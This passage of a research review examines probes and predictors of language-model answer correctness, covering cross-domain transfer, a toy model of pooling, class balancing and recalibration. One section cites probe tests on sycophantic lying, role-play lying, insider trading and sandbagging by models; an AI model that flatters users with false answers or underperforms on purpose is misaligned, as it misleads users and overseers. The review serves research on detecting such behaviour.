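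The researchers labeled the responses automatically because there were too many to label by hand. They compared each response with a reference answer using three measures: word overlap, a test of whether the response follows logically from the reference or the source text, and a score based on questions about the content. A response counted as faithful if it passed the logical test and scored above the median on the other two measures. It counted as a hallucination if it failed the test and scored below the median on both. Responses with mixed results fit neither label, which presumably removed many borderline cases and made prediction easier. Because the cutoffs were medians, each label also depended on how good the other responses were.

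Average accuracy across the 15 tasks was 84.32%, but it varied by task, with about 74% for dialogue and 96% for converting numbers between formats. The transfer tests were much less successful:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | New question-answering data | 73.32% |
| Question answering | Translation | 65.10% |
| Translation | New translation data | 73.81% |
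| Translation | Question answering | 37.50% |

The last figure is worse than tossing a coin. The predictor may have learned a pattern that predicts the opposite outcome in question answering, or it may rank questions reasonably well but use the wrong cutoff, because hallucination rates vary widely between tasks. AUROC would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report accuracy and F1, which both depend on the cutoff. They conclude that hidden states share features within a task but not across tasks.

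That conclusion is stronger than these tests can support. The study covers 700 datasets, but its transfer results concern only two tasks, and each test used a predictor trained on a single task. The TruthfulQA probe was likewise trained on a single dataset, and Liu and colleagues largely overcame the problem of poor transfer from one source by pooling datasets. Training a predictor on 14 of the 15 tasks and testing it on the last would have shown whether pooling also improves transfer when correctness is predicted before the model answers.

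Ji and colleagues also predicted Llama's hallucinations from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral 7B. Prediction accuracy fell only from 82.55% to 81.00% on question answering, and by less than four points on each of the other three tasks. Much of the predictor's signal therefore seems to reflect how hard a question is for models in general. This supports Kadavath and colleagues' worry about what P(IK) measures, though it may help predictors transfer between models.

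In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a small, more recent test of mixing training datasets for probes that make their prediction before the model answers. They trained linear probes to predict a model's success rate on a question, which they estimated from 100 sampled answers. Mixing TriviaQA with GSM8K helped on related datasets, but the effect on MMLU and GPQA was inconsistent. Two datasets may be too few to help with exam questions that resemble neither.

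### Choosing the right datasets

Some datasets are much better training material than others, which a count of datasets doesn't show. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on three sets of statements and tested each probe on the other sets. Probes trained on word definitions transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities. The proposed explanation is that the definitions cover many topics, so one dataset can provide some of the variety that otherwise comes from pooling several.

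Simple factual statements can even be better training data than questions from the benchmark used for testing. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements about six topics, including animals, cities, chemical symbols and Spanish words. They tested these probes on MMLU, the exam benchmark, using one correct and one incorrect option for each question. For comparison, they trained other probes on 70% of the MMLU data and tested them on the remaining 30%. The probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs than those trained on MMLU.

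One plausible reason is that an 8-billion-parameter model knows most of the simple facts but can't answer many MMLU questions. If so, the labels on the simple statements match what the model knows, while the MMLU labels often don't. The comparison may also favor the simple statements because the researchers chose the layer that best separated true from false statements in those six topics. MMLU probes might have done better with a different layer.

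Bao and colleagues also tested their probes on the model's own errors, which makes their result a useful check on the 41-dataset experiment. They sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.29% of the answers were correct. One of the probes accepted 80.26% of the answers, of which 64.06% were correct. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones. The probe had not trained on any trivia questions, so this is evidence of transfer, but a user would still see nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

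The choice of language model also matters. The same study trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones, such as a claim that a city is not in a certain country. Probes for Llama 2 7B failed on all six topics, as did those for its chat version, the main model in the 41-dataset experiment. Probes for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did better than chance on all six. Newer models might need fewer datasets to reach the same accuracy, or might gain more from the same number.

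Other recent work gives reasons to doubt that any boundary is universal. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on single datasets often failed on other tasks, and interpreted this as a sign that models represent truthfulness differently from task to task. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* points out that such failures do not rule out a shared direction that pooled training could find.

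*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer from arithmetic to factual statements depends on the prompt. Without instructions, a probe trained on one arithmetic task had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, while one trained on another arithmetic task transferred weakly. Telling the model to assess whether each statement was true improved the transfer, but probes still failed on harder tasks. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per dataset, so adding a dataset to their mixture generally added new wording as well as new content. Some of the benefit they attribute to varied datasets may come from varied prompts, which would be much easier to produce.

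## Why training on several domains at once finds a shared direction

Probes trained on a single dataset usually fail on other tasks, and their directions tend to be nearly orthogonal to one another. Yet the probe that Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets worked on new tasks. If each dataset has its own direction, it isn't obvious which direction a probe trained on many datasets learns.

One explanation is that each dataset's direction has a part common to all datasets and a part specific to that dataset. Pooling the datasets would keep the common part and average out the rest. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this idea, one using ordinary question sets and the other using different kinds of truth and lying.

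### From one dataset to three

Cho and colleagues use TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and FEVER (factual claims to verify). Their probes, like those of Liu and colleagues, predict whether supplied answers are correct. Cho and colleagues first compress the hidden state to five numbers with partial least squares, a method that finds the directions most closely tied to the correctness labels.

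One set of probes was trained on TruthfulQA alone, and the other with leave-one-out training across all four datasets. The table gives the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The last column gives the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. It is only a rough guide, because those probes used eight numbers instead of five.

| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three other datasets | The test dataset itself |
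|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |

Joint training helped all five larger models, closing between two-fifths and nine-tenths of the gap to probes trained on the test dataset. It did very little for GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, even though the last column shows that GPT-2's hidden states contain some signal about correctness.

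The reason for this difference is unclear. The three GPT-2 models have fewer than a billion parameters and no instruction tuning, while the other five are larger and instruction-tuned. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that probes for simple true and false statements transferred better in larger models of a single family, Llama 2. That makes size a plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out instruction tuning.

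The size of the gains is also uncertain. Mistral's transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20 between runs. For Qwen2 1.5B, the paper's scores on the individual datasets average about 0.65, not the 0.532 in its main results, and using that average would cut the gain from 0.32 to 0.20. The researchers tried only TruthfulQA as a single source. A probe trained on CommonsenseQA alone might have done well on SciQ, since both contain fairly ordinary questions.

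A probe trained on a single dataset transfers poorly partly because it fits noise. When trained on TruthfulQA using all 3,584 numbers of Qwen2 7B's hidden state, a probe scored 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA. Compressing the state to five numbers raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.61, with no new training data. So TruthfulQA alone contained some transferable signal that the full-size probe didn't capture.

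Asking the model directly remains a strong alternative. P(True) averaged about 0.94 for Qwen2 7B on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, slightly above the jointly trained probe's 0.905. On TruthfulQA, where the model tends to treat the misconceptions as true, P(True) fell to 0.48, while a probe trained on that dataset reached 0.93.

### A toy model of pooling

The following model is an invented illustration, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. Suppose that in domain i, the average hidden state for correct answers differs from the average for incorrect answers by

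dᵢ = s + 2uᵢ.

Here s is a direction of length 1 that every domain shares, and uᵢ is a direction of length 1 that belongs to domain i alone. All these directions are at right angles to one another. A mass-mean probe trained on one domain points along dᵢ, so its cosine with the shared direction is 1/√(1 + 4), or 0.45. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite.)

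Now pool D domains, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from each. The mean difference becomes

s + (2/D)(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_D).

Averaging across domains leaves the shared part with a length of 1 because it is the same in every domain. The domain-specific parts point in different directions, so their average has a length of 2/√D. The pooled probe's cosine with the shared direction is therefore 1/√(1 + 4/D).

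To turn this into AUROC, suppose also that individual answers scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Training domains | Cosine with shared direction | AUROC, new domain | AUROC, training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 41 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

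Going from one domain to four raises the cosine by 0.26. The next 12 domains add 0.18, and the 25 after that add 0.06. With many domains, the cosine falls short of 1 by about 2/D, where D is the number of domains, so halving the gap takes twice as many domains. More examples from the same domains don't help, because they only give a better estimate of directions that still contain the domain-specific parts. That would explain why ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800 in the 41-dataset experiment.

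In the toy model, AUROC on a new domain reaches only 0.76 even with unlimited training domains, while a probe trained on the new domain's own labels reaches 0.94. Pooling can recover the shared direction perfectly and still do worse than local training, because the shared direction omits everything specific to the new domain.

The toy model does not fully describe real datasets. In the model, training on three domains instead of one can increase the separation between correct and incorrect answers in a new domain by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7, however strong the domain-specific parts are. Qwen2 7B's rise from 0.660 to 0.905 implies a factor of about three if the scores follow bell curves with equal spread. The most likely reason is that SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER have more in common with one another than any of them has with TruthfulQA. If so, much of the gain came from adding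 datasets more similar to the test data.

### Domains that point the other way

Averaging relies on the shared part having the same sign in every domain. If one of four training domains has −s in place of s, the pooled probe's cosine with the shared direction falls from 0.71 to 0.45, the same as with a single domain. With 16 domains, one reversal lowers the cosine only from 0.89 to 0.87.

A reversed domain is a bigger problem when it is the new domain. The probe then ranks wrong answers above right ones, and training on more domains makes this worse because the probe follows the shared direction more closely. Its AUROC falls from 0.38 after training on one domain to 0.25 after training on 41.

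Reversals happen in real models. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets, but in the 70-billion-parameter version they separated in the same direction. Layer depth also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* describes probes that separated simple facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions of the same facts, but in the middle layers they transferred well.

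A probe trained on one kind of statement probably fails on others because it learns something that merely accompanies truth in its training data, such as association. Paris and France are as closely associated in "Paris is not in France", which is false, as in "Paris is in France", which is true, so a probe that detects association will get the negated statement wrong. Training on both kinds of statement prevents the probe from relying on association, because association accompanies truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other.

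In the toy model's terms, the association is the domain-specific part. It has opposite signs in the two domains and cancels exactly, so two well-chosen domains can do what would otherwise take dozens. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposite statements improved transfer. Adding negated city statements helped mostly on other negated statements, but adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also helped on datasets very different from both.

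Wording alone doesn't explain this transfer. In *How High Is 0.6? (2026)*, a classifier that saw only the words of the city statements and their negations scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, while the probes had accuracies of 0.96 in the 13B model and 0.99 in the 70B model.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests transfer between domains that differ in what makes a statement true. Its main model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Five of the datasets contain true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fictional worlds and ethics.

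Two more datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different option. If the model switched to the user's option, they counted the new answer as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so they counted true statements as lies. They also used existing tests of insider trading, role-playing and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

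| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Empirical facts | 0.99 |
| Single types of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five types of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes transferred well among the five types of truth and to some of the existing tests of lying, but they were close to useless on the two new kinds of lie.

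The researchers' labels partly explain the reversed score of 0.28. These expectation-inverted labels mark true statements as lies, so a probe that learned literal truth from this dataset would learn it backwards. A probe that learned only this would score close to 0 on the ordinary statements. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe learned a mixture of literal truth and something specific to the prompt.

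A probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. It even handled the expectation-inverted data, where the same kind of statement takes the opposite label. The researchers take this as evidence of a general truth direction.

But every test domain was also in the training data, and a probe can work on all its training domains by adding up their separate directions, even if they share none. When the shared direction is removed from the toy model, so that each of four domains has only its own part, a pooled probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.76 on all four, but it scores 0.5 on a fifth domain.

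The researchers consider this possibility after an experiment in which they pushed Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity along various truth directions. Most of the domain-specific directions made correct answers to factual questions more likely relative to wrong ones, while the general direction had the opposite effect. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific directions that is useful for detecting falsehoods but that the model itself doesn't rely on. The effects were small, though, and the general direction was also derived from sycophancy data, which had little to do with the test questions.

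Assistant training seems to widen one of these gaps. When the researchers trained probes on the non-ethical types of truth and tested them on sycophantic lying, AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, and 0.62 and 0.59 in their respective chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar change only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. Developers therefore can't assume that a predictor's transfer results on a base model will hold after further training.

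### When the angle between probes misleads

Much of the case against a shared direction rests on low cosines between probes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions from ARC-Challenge (school science questions), MMLU biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair has a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines are below 0.17 in absolute value.

These figures are compatible with a shared direction. In the toy model, all domains share a direction, but the cosine between any two single-domain probes is only 0.2 because their domain-specific parts are larger than the shared part and unrelated to each other.

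The HaluEval result from Cho and colleagues is harder to explain. HaluEval is a benchmark of hallucinated answers that pairs each question with a passage of text. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.99. The absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.08. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that the signal is present but lies in a different direction. But if hidden states vary equally in all directions, a probe at right angles to the signal should have an AUROC of about 0.5, whereas an AUROC of 0.18 means the probe mostly ranked correct and hallucinated answers in the wrong order.

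Two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still produce strongly correlated scores, because hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose a hidden state consists of three uncorrelated numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 100 and the other two with a standard deviation of 1. If one probe has weights (0.1, 1, 0) and another has (−0.1, 0, 1), the cosine between them is −0.01. But the first number causes most of the variation in both scores, with opposite signs, so the correlation between the scores is −0.99.

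*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* corrects for this with the Mahalanobis cosine,

(a·Σb) / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb)),

where a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction and how they vary together. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Definitions and empirical facts, which transfer almost perfectly, have an ordinary cosine near zero.

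The 98% is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. When the test domain's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also do well. Computing the measure requires a probe trained on labeled data from the test domain, so developers can use it to explain a transfer failure but not to predict one before labeling data from that domain.

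The HaluEval probes also probably don't detect correctness. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.977 on HaluEval after training there, but only 0.546 on CommonsenseQA. A model that weak is unlikely to be checking facts, so the probe may be picking up how the hallucinated answers are written. Cho and colleagues excluded HaluEval from their averages, and their joint-training results don't cover the dataset where transfer failed worst.

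### What to expect on an unseen domain

If there is one universal direction, a probe's score on a new domain should rise with the number of training domains and then level off, as in the toy model. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why such a direction might form. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict the next words better by tracking whether the preceding text is true. The researchers trained a one-layer network on artificial data with this property. The network first memorized individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line.

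*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* argues the opposite, that correctness has a different direction in each task. Its researchers trained probes on six of seven datasets, which included trivia, biology and mathematics, and tested them on the seventh. These probes scored well below probes trained on the seventh dataset. The researchers also used the seventh dataset's labels to look for the best weighted sum of the other six datasets' probes, but this still did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh.

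Both results would also occur in the toy model, where a shared direction exists by construction. No combination of other domains' probes can recover the part specific to the new domain. The experiment shows that this part exists, but it doesn't show that the shared part is missing. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Cho and colleagues report a large gain from joint training over training on TruthfulQA, but their jointly trained probes also perform worse than probes trained on the test dataset.

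*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that general, partly shared and domain-specific directions coexist. To test this, the researchers erased the information that identified one type of truth and retrained the probes. The new probes still worked on their own domains and on some others, but failed completely on the rest. The researchers then fitted a model of overlapping directions to these results, and directions shared by three to six domains received the most weight.

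On this view, a predictor's score on a new domain depends on which directions that domain shares with the training data. The predictor would do nearly as well on some domains as if they had been in the training mixture, and would stay near chance on others however many unrelated domains a developer added. An average over the left-out domains would hide these differences, so each domain needs a separate score.

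The spectrum view fits the current evidence best. Purely separate directions can't easily explain the gains from joint training, and a single universal direction doesn't explain why probes that transfer so well between types of truth fail on sycophantic lying. But the spectrum view can accommodate almost any pattern of successes and failures, so it would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which new domains probes will fail on.

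The studies also differ in whose answers they use. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* tests models on answers they generated, while Cho and colleagues supply the answers. In a separate check on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. This drop of 0.27 on the same dataset is larger than the gain Qwen2 7B got from joint training. A shared direction for judging supplied answers may therefore be much less useful for catching a model's own mistakes.

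## Balancing domains and correct-answer rates in a mixture

In the toy model of pooling, every domain supplied as many correct answers as incorrect ones, which is rare in real mixtures. A language model might get 90% of trivia questions right but only 30% of mathematics problems, and a predictor trained on both can then score well just by distinguishing trivia from mathematics.

### The domain shortcut

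Take 1,000 graded answers from each of these two domains. Overall, 60% are correct. A predictor that knows only this pooled rate outputs 0.6 every time, and its log loss (the cross-entropy loss averaged over answers) is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673.

A predictor that uses only the domain outputs 0.9 for trivia and 0.3 for mathematics. Its loss is 0.325 on trivia and 0.611 on mathematics, which averages 0.468. This is a 30% improvement, but the predictor still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either domain.

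Its AUROC on the mixture is 0.81, which looks respectable. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula that shows where such a number comes from:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups).

λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs whose answers come from the same group. In the example, 31% of pairs come from the same domain, and the predictor scores 0.5 on them. It scores 0.95 on the rest, because nearly all of them combine a correct trivia answer with an incorrect mathematics answer. With 41 domains of equal size and equal correct-answer rates, only one pair in 41 would come from the same domain, so a pooled AUROC would barely reflect how well the predictor ranks answers within domains.

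The same thing happens with individual questions, some of which are much easier than others. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares several reasoning attempts per question, and 99.05% of its correct–incorrect pairs came from different questions. One confidence score had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question. This gap is a problem for a predictor that is supposed to judge answers, but not for one that works before the answer, such as P(IK), which should measure question difficulty.

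### What happens in a new domain

The shortcut does no harm if the predictor will see only the same two domains with the same correct-answer rates. But if it is used on physics problems that look like mathematics, and the model gets 80% of them right, the predictor will still output 0.3 for every answer. Its log loss will be 1.03, worse than the 0.69 from always outputting 0.5, and a user who accepts only answers scored above 0.5 will reject them all.

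If the model answers trivia correctly more often than mathematics in the training mixture, a predictor that learns this difference can rank questions in the wrong order on a new test. For example, a science exam might have 50 recall questions, of which the model gets 40% right, and 50 calculations, of which it gets 80% right. A predictor that scores all the recall questions as trivia and all the calculations as mathematics would have an AUROC of 0.29, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

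Similarly, *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) found that detectors that mark unsupported words in a model's answer tended to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. One detector was trained on data in which 96% of examples contained a hallucination. Its F1 score for finding hallucinated words, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.55 on two datasets with many such words, but 0.07 on questions answered from a supplied passage, where about 4% of words were hallucinated. Another detector, trained on data with few hallucinations, flagged too few words on other datasets.

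F1 depends on how common hallucinations are, and the datasets differ in other ways, so the training rate probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Choosing a cutoff is a related difficulty. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on left-out datasets and found that the best cutoff ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

### Ways to balance a mixture

The usual first step is to take equal numbers of answers from each domain. This stops a large dataset from dominating, and it may do little harm, since Liu and colleagues' probes needed only a few examples per dataset. But it doesn't remove the shortcut, which appears in the example above even though the domains there have equal numbers of answers.

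Removing the shortcut requires equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers within each domain. Balancing only the total doesn't work, as the table shows for the same 2,000 answers.

| Training set | Trivia, correct / incorrect | Mathematics, correct / incorrect | Answers kept | AUROC from domain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 900 / 100 | 300 / 700 | 2,000 | 0.81 |
| Balanced in total | 600 / 100 | 200 / 700 | 1,600 | 0.81 |
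| Balanced within each domain | 100 / 100 | 300 / 300 | 800 | 0.50 |
| Balanced within domains, equal domains | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 400 | 0.50 |

The last row discards four-fifths of the labels, and losses on this scale occur in practice. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) started with 10,793 examples of one class and 2,313 of the other, and kept 2,313 of each. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also cut its data to equal classes before testing whether a probe for invented author names would work on titles, venues and years.

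Balancing within domains removes the average difference in correct-answer rates between trivia and mathematics, but not the differences between topics within trivia. A predictor can still learn that questions about sport are easy and questions about painting are hard.

Weighting the loss balances correct and incorrect answers without discarding any. If a share r of a domain's answers are correct, each correct answer gets the weight 0.5/r and each incorrect one 0.5/(1 − r). In trivia, where r is 0.9, these weights are 0.56 and 5. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used similar class weights because most of its reasoning models' intermediate answers were correct.

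The weights can't create information that the data lack, though. A standard measure of effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 360 for the 1,000 weighted trivia answers. That beats the 200 left after discarding, but half the trivia loss now rests on 100 incorrect answers, and any grading mistakes among them carry the same extra weight. (Some methods instead give more weight to whichever domain the predictor does worst on, which is a different aim.)

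When each question has several sampled answers, researchers can also discard questions that the model always or never gets right. This removes the easiest cases of the question-level shortcut. *Inside-Out* used a similar filter. The filter makes little sense for training P(IK), because it would remove the clearest examples.

Which questions remain after filtering depends partly on chance. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, all ten of its samples will be correct in 35% of cases, and the question will be dropped because it has no incorrect samples. The remaining questions are also much harder for a predictor. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe had an AUROC of 0.948 on all TriviaQA answers but 0.743 within the 266 questions that had both correct and incorrect samples. Across all the paper's datasets, within-question AUROC was 0.650 and 0.637 for two models,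 about the same as from counting how often each answer appeared.

The signal that remains when comparing answers to the same question may still be superficial. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 73 pairs of partly written answers, where both answers in a pair were to the same question but only one ended up correct. The probe ranked 74% of the pairs correctly, against 52% for a baseline built from question features and token probabilities, but a classifier that saw only the words written so far reached 75%.

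### Restoring the probabilities

A predictor trained on balanced data learns that half of all answers are correct. Used on trivia, it will be badly underconfident. The correction is to shift its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the target rate − log-odds of the training rate.

For example, a predictor trained at a 50% correct-answer rate might give a score of 0.70, which has log-odds of 0.85. Subtracting the log-odds of the training rate (0) and adding those of a 90% target rate (2.20) gives 3.04, or a probability of about 0.95. In mathematics, with a target rate of 30%, the same score becomes 0.50.

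The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that an answer is correct equal the domain's overall odds of correctness multiplied by how much more often the predictor's evidence appears with correct answers than with incorrect ones. Balancing changes only the first factor, so the correction divides the predicted odds by the training odds and multiplies them by the target odds.

This adjustment adds the domain's known correct-answer rate back after training, so the predictor has to rely on other evidence during training. It shifts every score within a domain by the same amount in log-odds, so the ranking within that domain stays the same.

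*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, a medical study that used simulations and ovarian cancer data, tried discarding common cases, repeating rare ones and generating artificial ones. All three methods made logistic regression strongly overestimate the rare outcome, and none raised AUROC. Moving the decision threshold instead gave similar classification results. These findings are a good argument against balancing a single domain, but they don't settle whether to balance a mixture, where the purpose is to stop the predictor from learning the domain.

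Some kinds of balancing don't need the correction. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) selected training questions to represent high and low sampling consistency more evenly, which lowered the average accuracy of the training sets. Because it selected questions by consistency rather than correctness, the share of correct answers at each level of consistency should have stayed the same.

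### When the rate or the assumption is wrong

The formula assumes that the class rates change but the features of each class do not, as *Shift Happens* (2021) states. For correctness predictors, this means that correct answers must have the same distribution of features in training and in use, and so must incorrect ones. Discarding examples at random within a domain guarantees this, but moving to a new domain doesn't, since the model's mistakes in law may be very different from its mistakes in trivia. The old probabilities must also be accurate for the training data, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that most classifiers need calibrating first.

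The correction also requires an estimate of the target rate. Grading 16 answers from a domain with a 90% rate gives a standard error of 7.5 points. An error of up to that size could move the corrected 0.95 anywhere from 0.92 to 0.99.

One can estimate the correct-answer rate without labels by guessing a rate, correcting all the scores for it, taking their average as the new rate, and repeating until the rate settles. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tried this on language models that judge other models' answers by stating a probability of correctness. They first fitted a curve to each judge's scores in one domain, then applied it in another.

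The method worked when Afrin and Shihab constructed a test in which only the correct-answer rate changed. The Brier score fell from 0.233 to 0.214, and to 0.173 when they supplied the true class ratio. On 448 real transfers between eight domains, the method made the average Brier score 0.023 worse than that of the judges' raw scores, while the uncorrected curve made it 0.052 better. Afrin and Shihab conclude that real changes of domain involve more than a change in the correct-answer rate. They are probably right, but each estimate on the real transfers used only 16 unlabeled scores, far fewer than in the constructed tests, so some of the failure may be noise.

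Labels from the target domain worked better. Temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by one fitted constant, improved the average Brier score by 0.171 when fitted on 16 graded target answers. Fitting the constant on all the other domains pooled did nearly as well, at 0.163, but worsened the score in 17% of transfers, compared with 9% when fitted on target answers. Both averages are uncertain because each domain had only 40 questions. For a developer with no labels in the new domain, pooling was clearly the best option tested. *Generalized Correctness Models* set aside far more data for recalibration, 5% of each dataset, or about 700 answers.

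Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabeled target data alone. Two new domains could have identical questions and scores, but with a quarter of the answers correct in one and three-quarters in the other. Without labels, a method must give the same estimate for both, so it will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

### Few-shot recalibration

In earlier work, *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) tried to infer the needed correction from the questions themselves. They observed that good average calibration can hide opposite errors, and gave the example of a model whose overconfidence in mathematics cancels out its underconfidence in history. They measured the same effect across MMLU subjects, where a model's ECE was 0.02 on five subjects combined but 250% higher on virology alone.

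The researchers' recalibrator is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model. It reads 20 unlabeled questions and predicts, for each of ten confidence thresholds, what share of the answers above that threshold will be correct. To train it, they built 20,000 artificial mixtures of domains, such as 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology, and computed the true shares for each mixture from labeled data. The recalibrator uses the same information as the domain shortcut, but only to adjust confidence that the language model has already produced.

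Average ECE on new mixtures of MMLU subjects fell from 0.109 to 0.074 for Llama 65B and from 0.063 to 0.053 for Google's PaLM 2 Large. Knowing each mixture's curve perfectly would have reduced it to 0.016 and 0.009, respectively, so most of the error remained.

The MMLU mixtures were new, but their subjects had all appeared in training. The only test on unseen domains used XNLI, a multilingual dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On XNLI, the recalibrator found a threshold that achieved 90% precision for 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for a single average curve. Each of XNLI's 150 domains pairs one of ten genres with one of 15 languages. The researchers held out only ten of these pairs, so the recalibrator had almost certainly seen the same genres and languages in other pairs.

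Temperature scaling on 20 labeled examples did worse in these tests than no recalibration, which seems to contradict Afrin and Shihab. The results probably differ because the initial calibration errors did. PaLM 2's ECE was 0.063 before any correction, and noise from 20 labels can easily exceed that. The judges' raw ECE was 0.393, so even a rough correction helped.

More recent methods replace the missing labels with another signal. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) runs a correctness probe on unlabeled questions from the new domain and fits a rising curve from the model's original confidence to the probe's predictions. It shows that the probe's individual mistakes don't matter if they average out at each confidence level, but that adding more questions doesn't remove a constant bias. A probe that has learned the domain shortcut could have this bias. *Test-time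 Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses agreement among sampled answers instead.

### How much balancing is enough?

No published experiment seems to vary only the correct-answer rate in the training data of a correctness probe or of a model fine-tuned to state its confidence. None of the pooling experiments described so far compared different domain weights either. The case for balancing within domains therefore rests on the arithmetic above, and nobody has shown how much balancing improves transfer.

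The closest comparisons come from studies that train models to decline questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) varied the share of unanswerable problems in reinforcement learning from 0% to 50%. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on unanswerable questions was below 0.2 at 0% and 1%, about 0.8 at 10%, and 0.95 at 30% and 50%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from about 0.55 at 0% to 0.45 at 50%. A smaller mathematics model hardly refused until the share reached 30%.

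*Omni-Persona* (2026) found a steeper trade-off in a model that handles text, images and sound. Moving from no unanswerable examples to equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable ones raised correct refusals from 0.6% to 63.0% but cut recall on answerable questions from 43.0% to 24.3%. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), raising the share of refusal examples from 10% to 50% reduced accuracy by only 6.2%.

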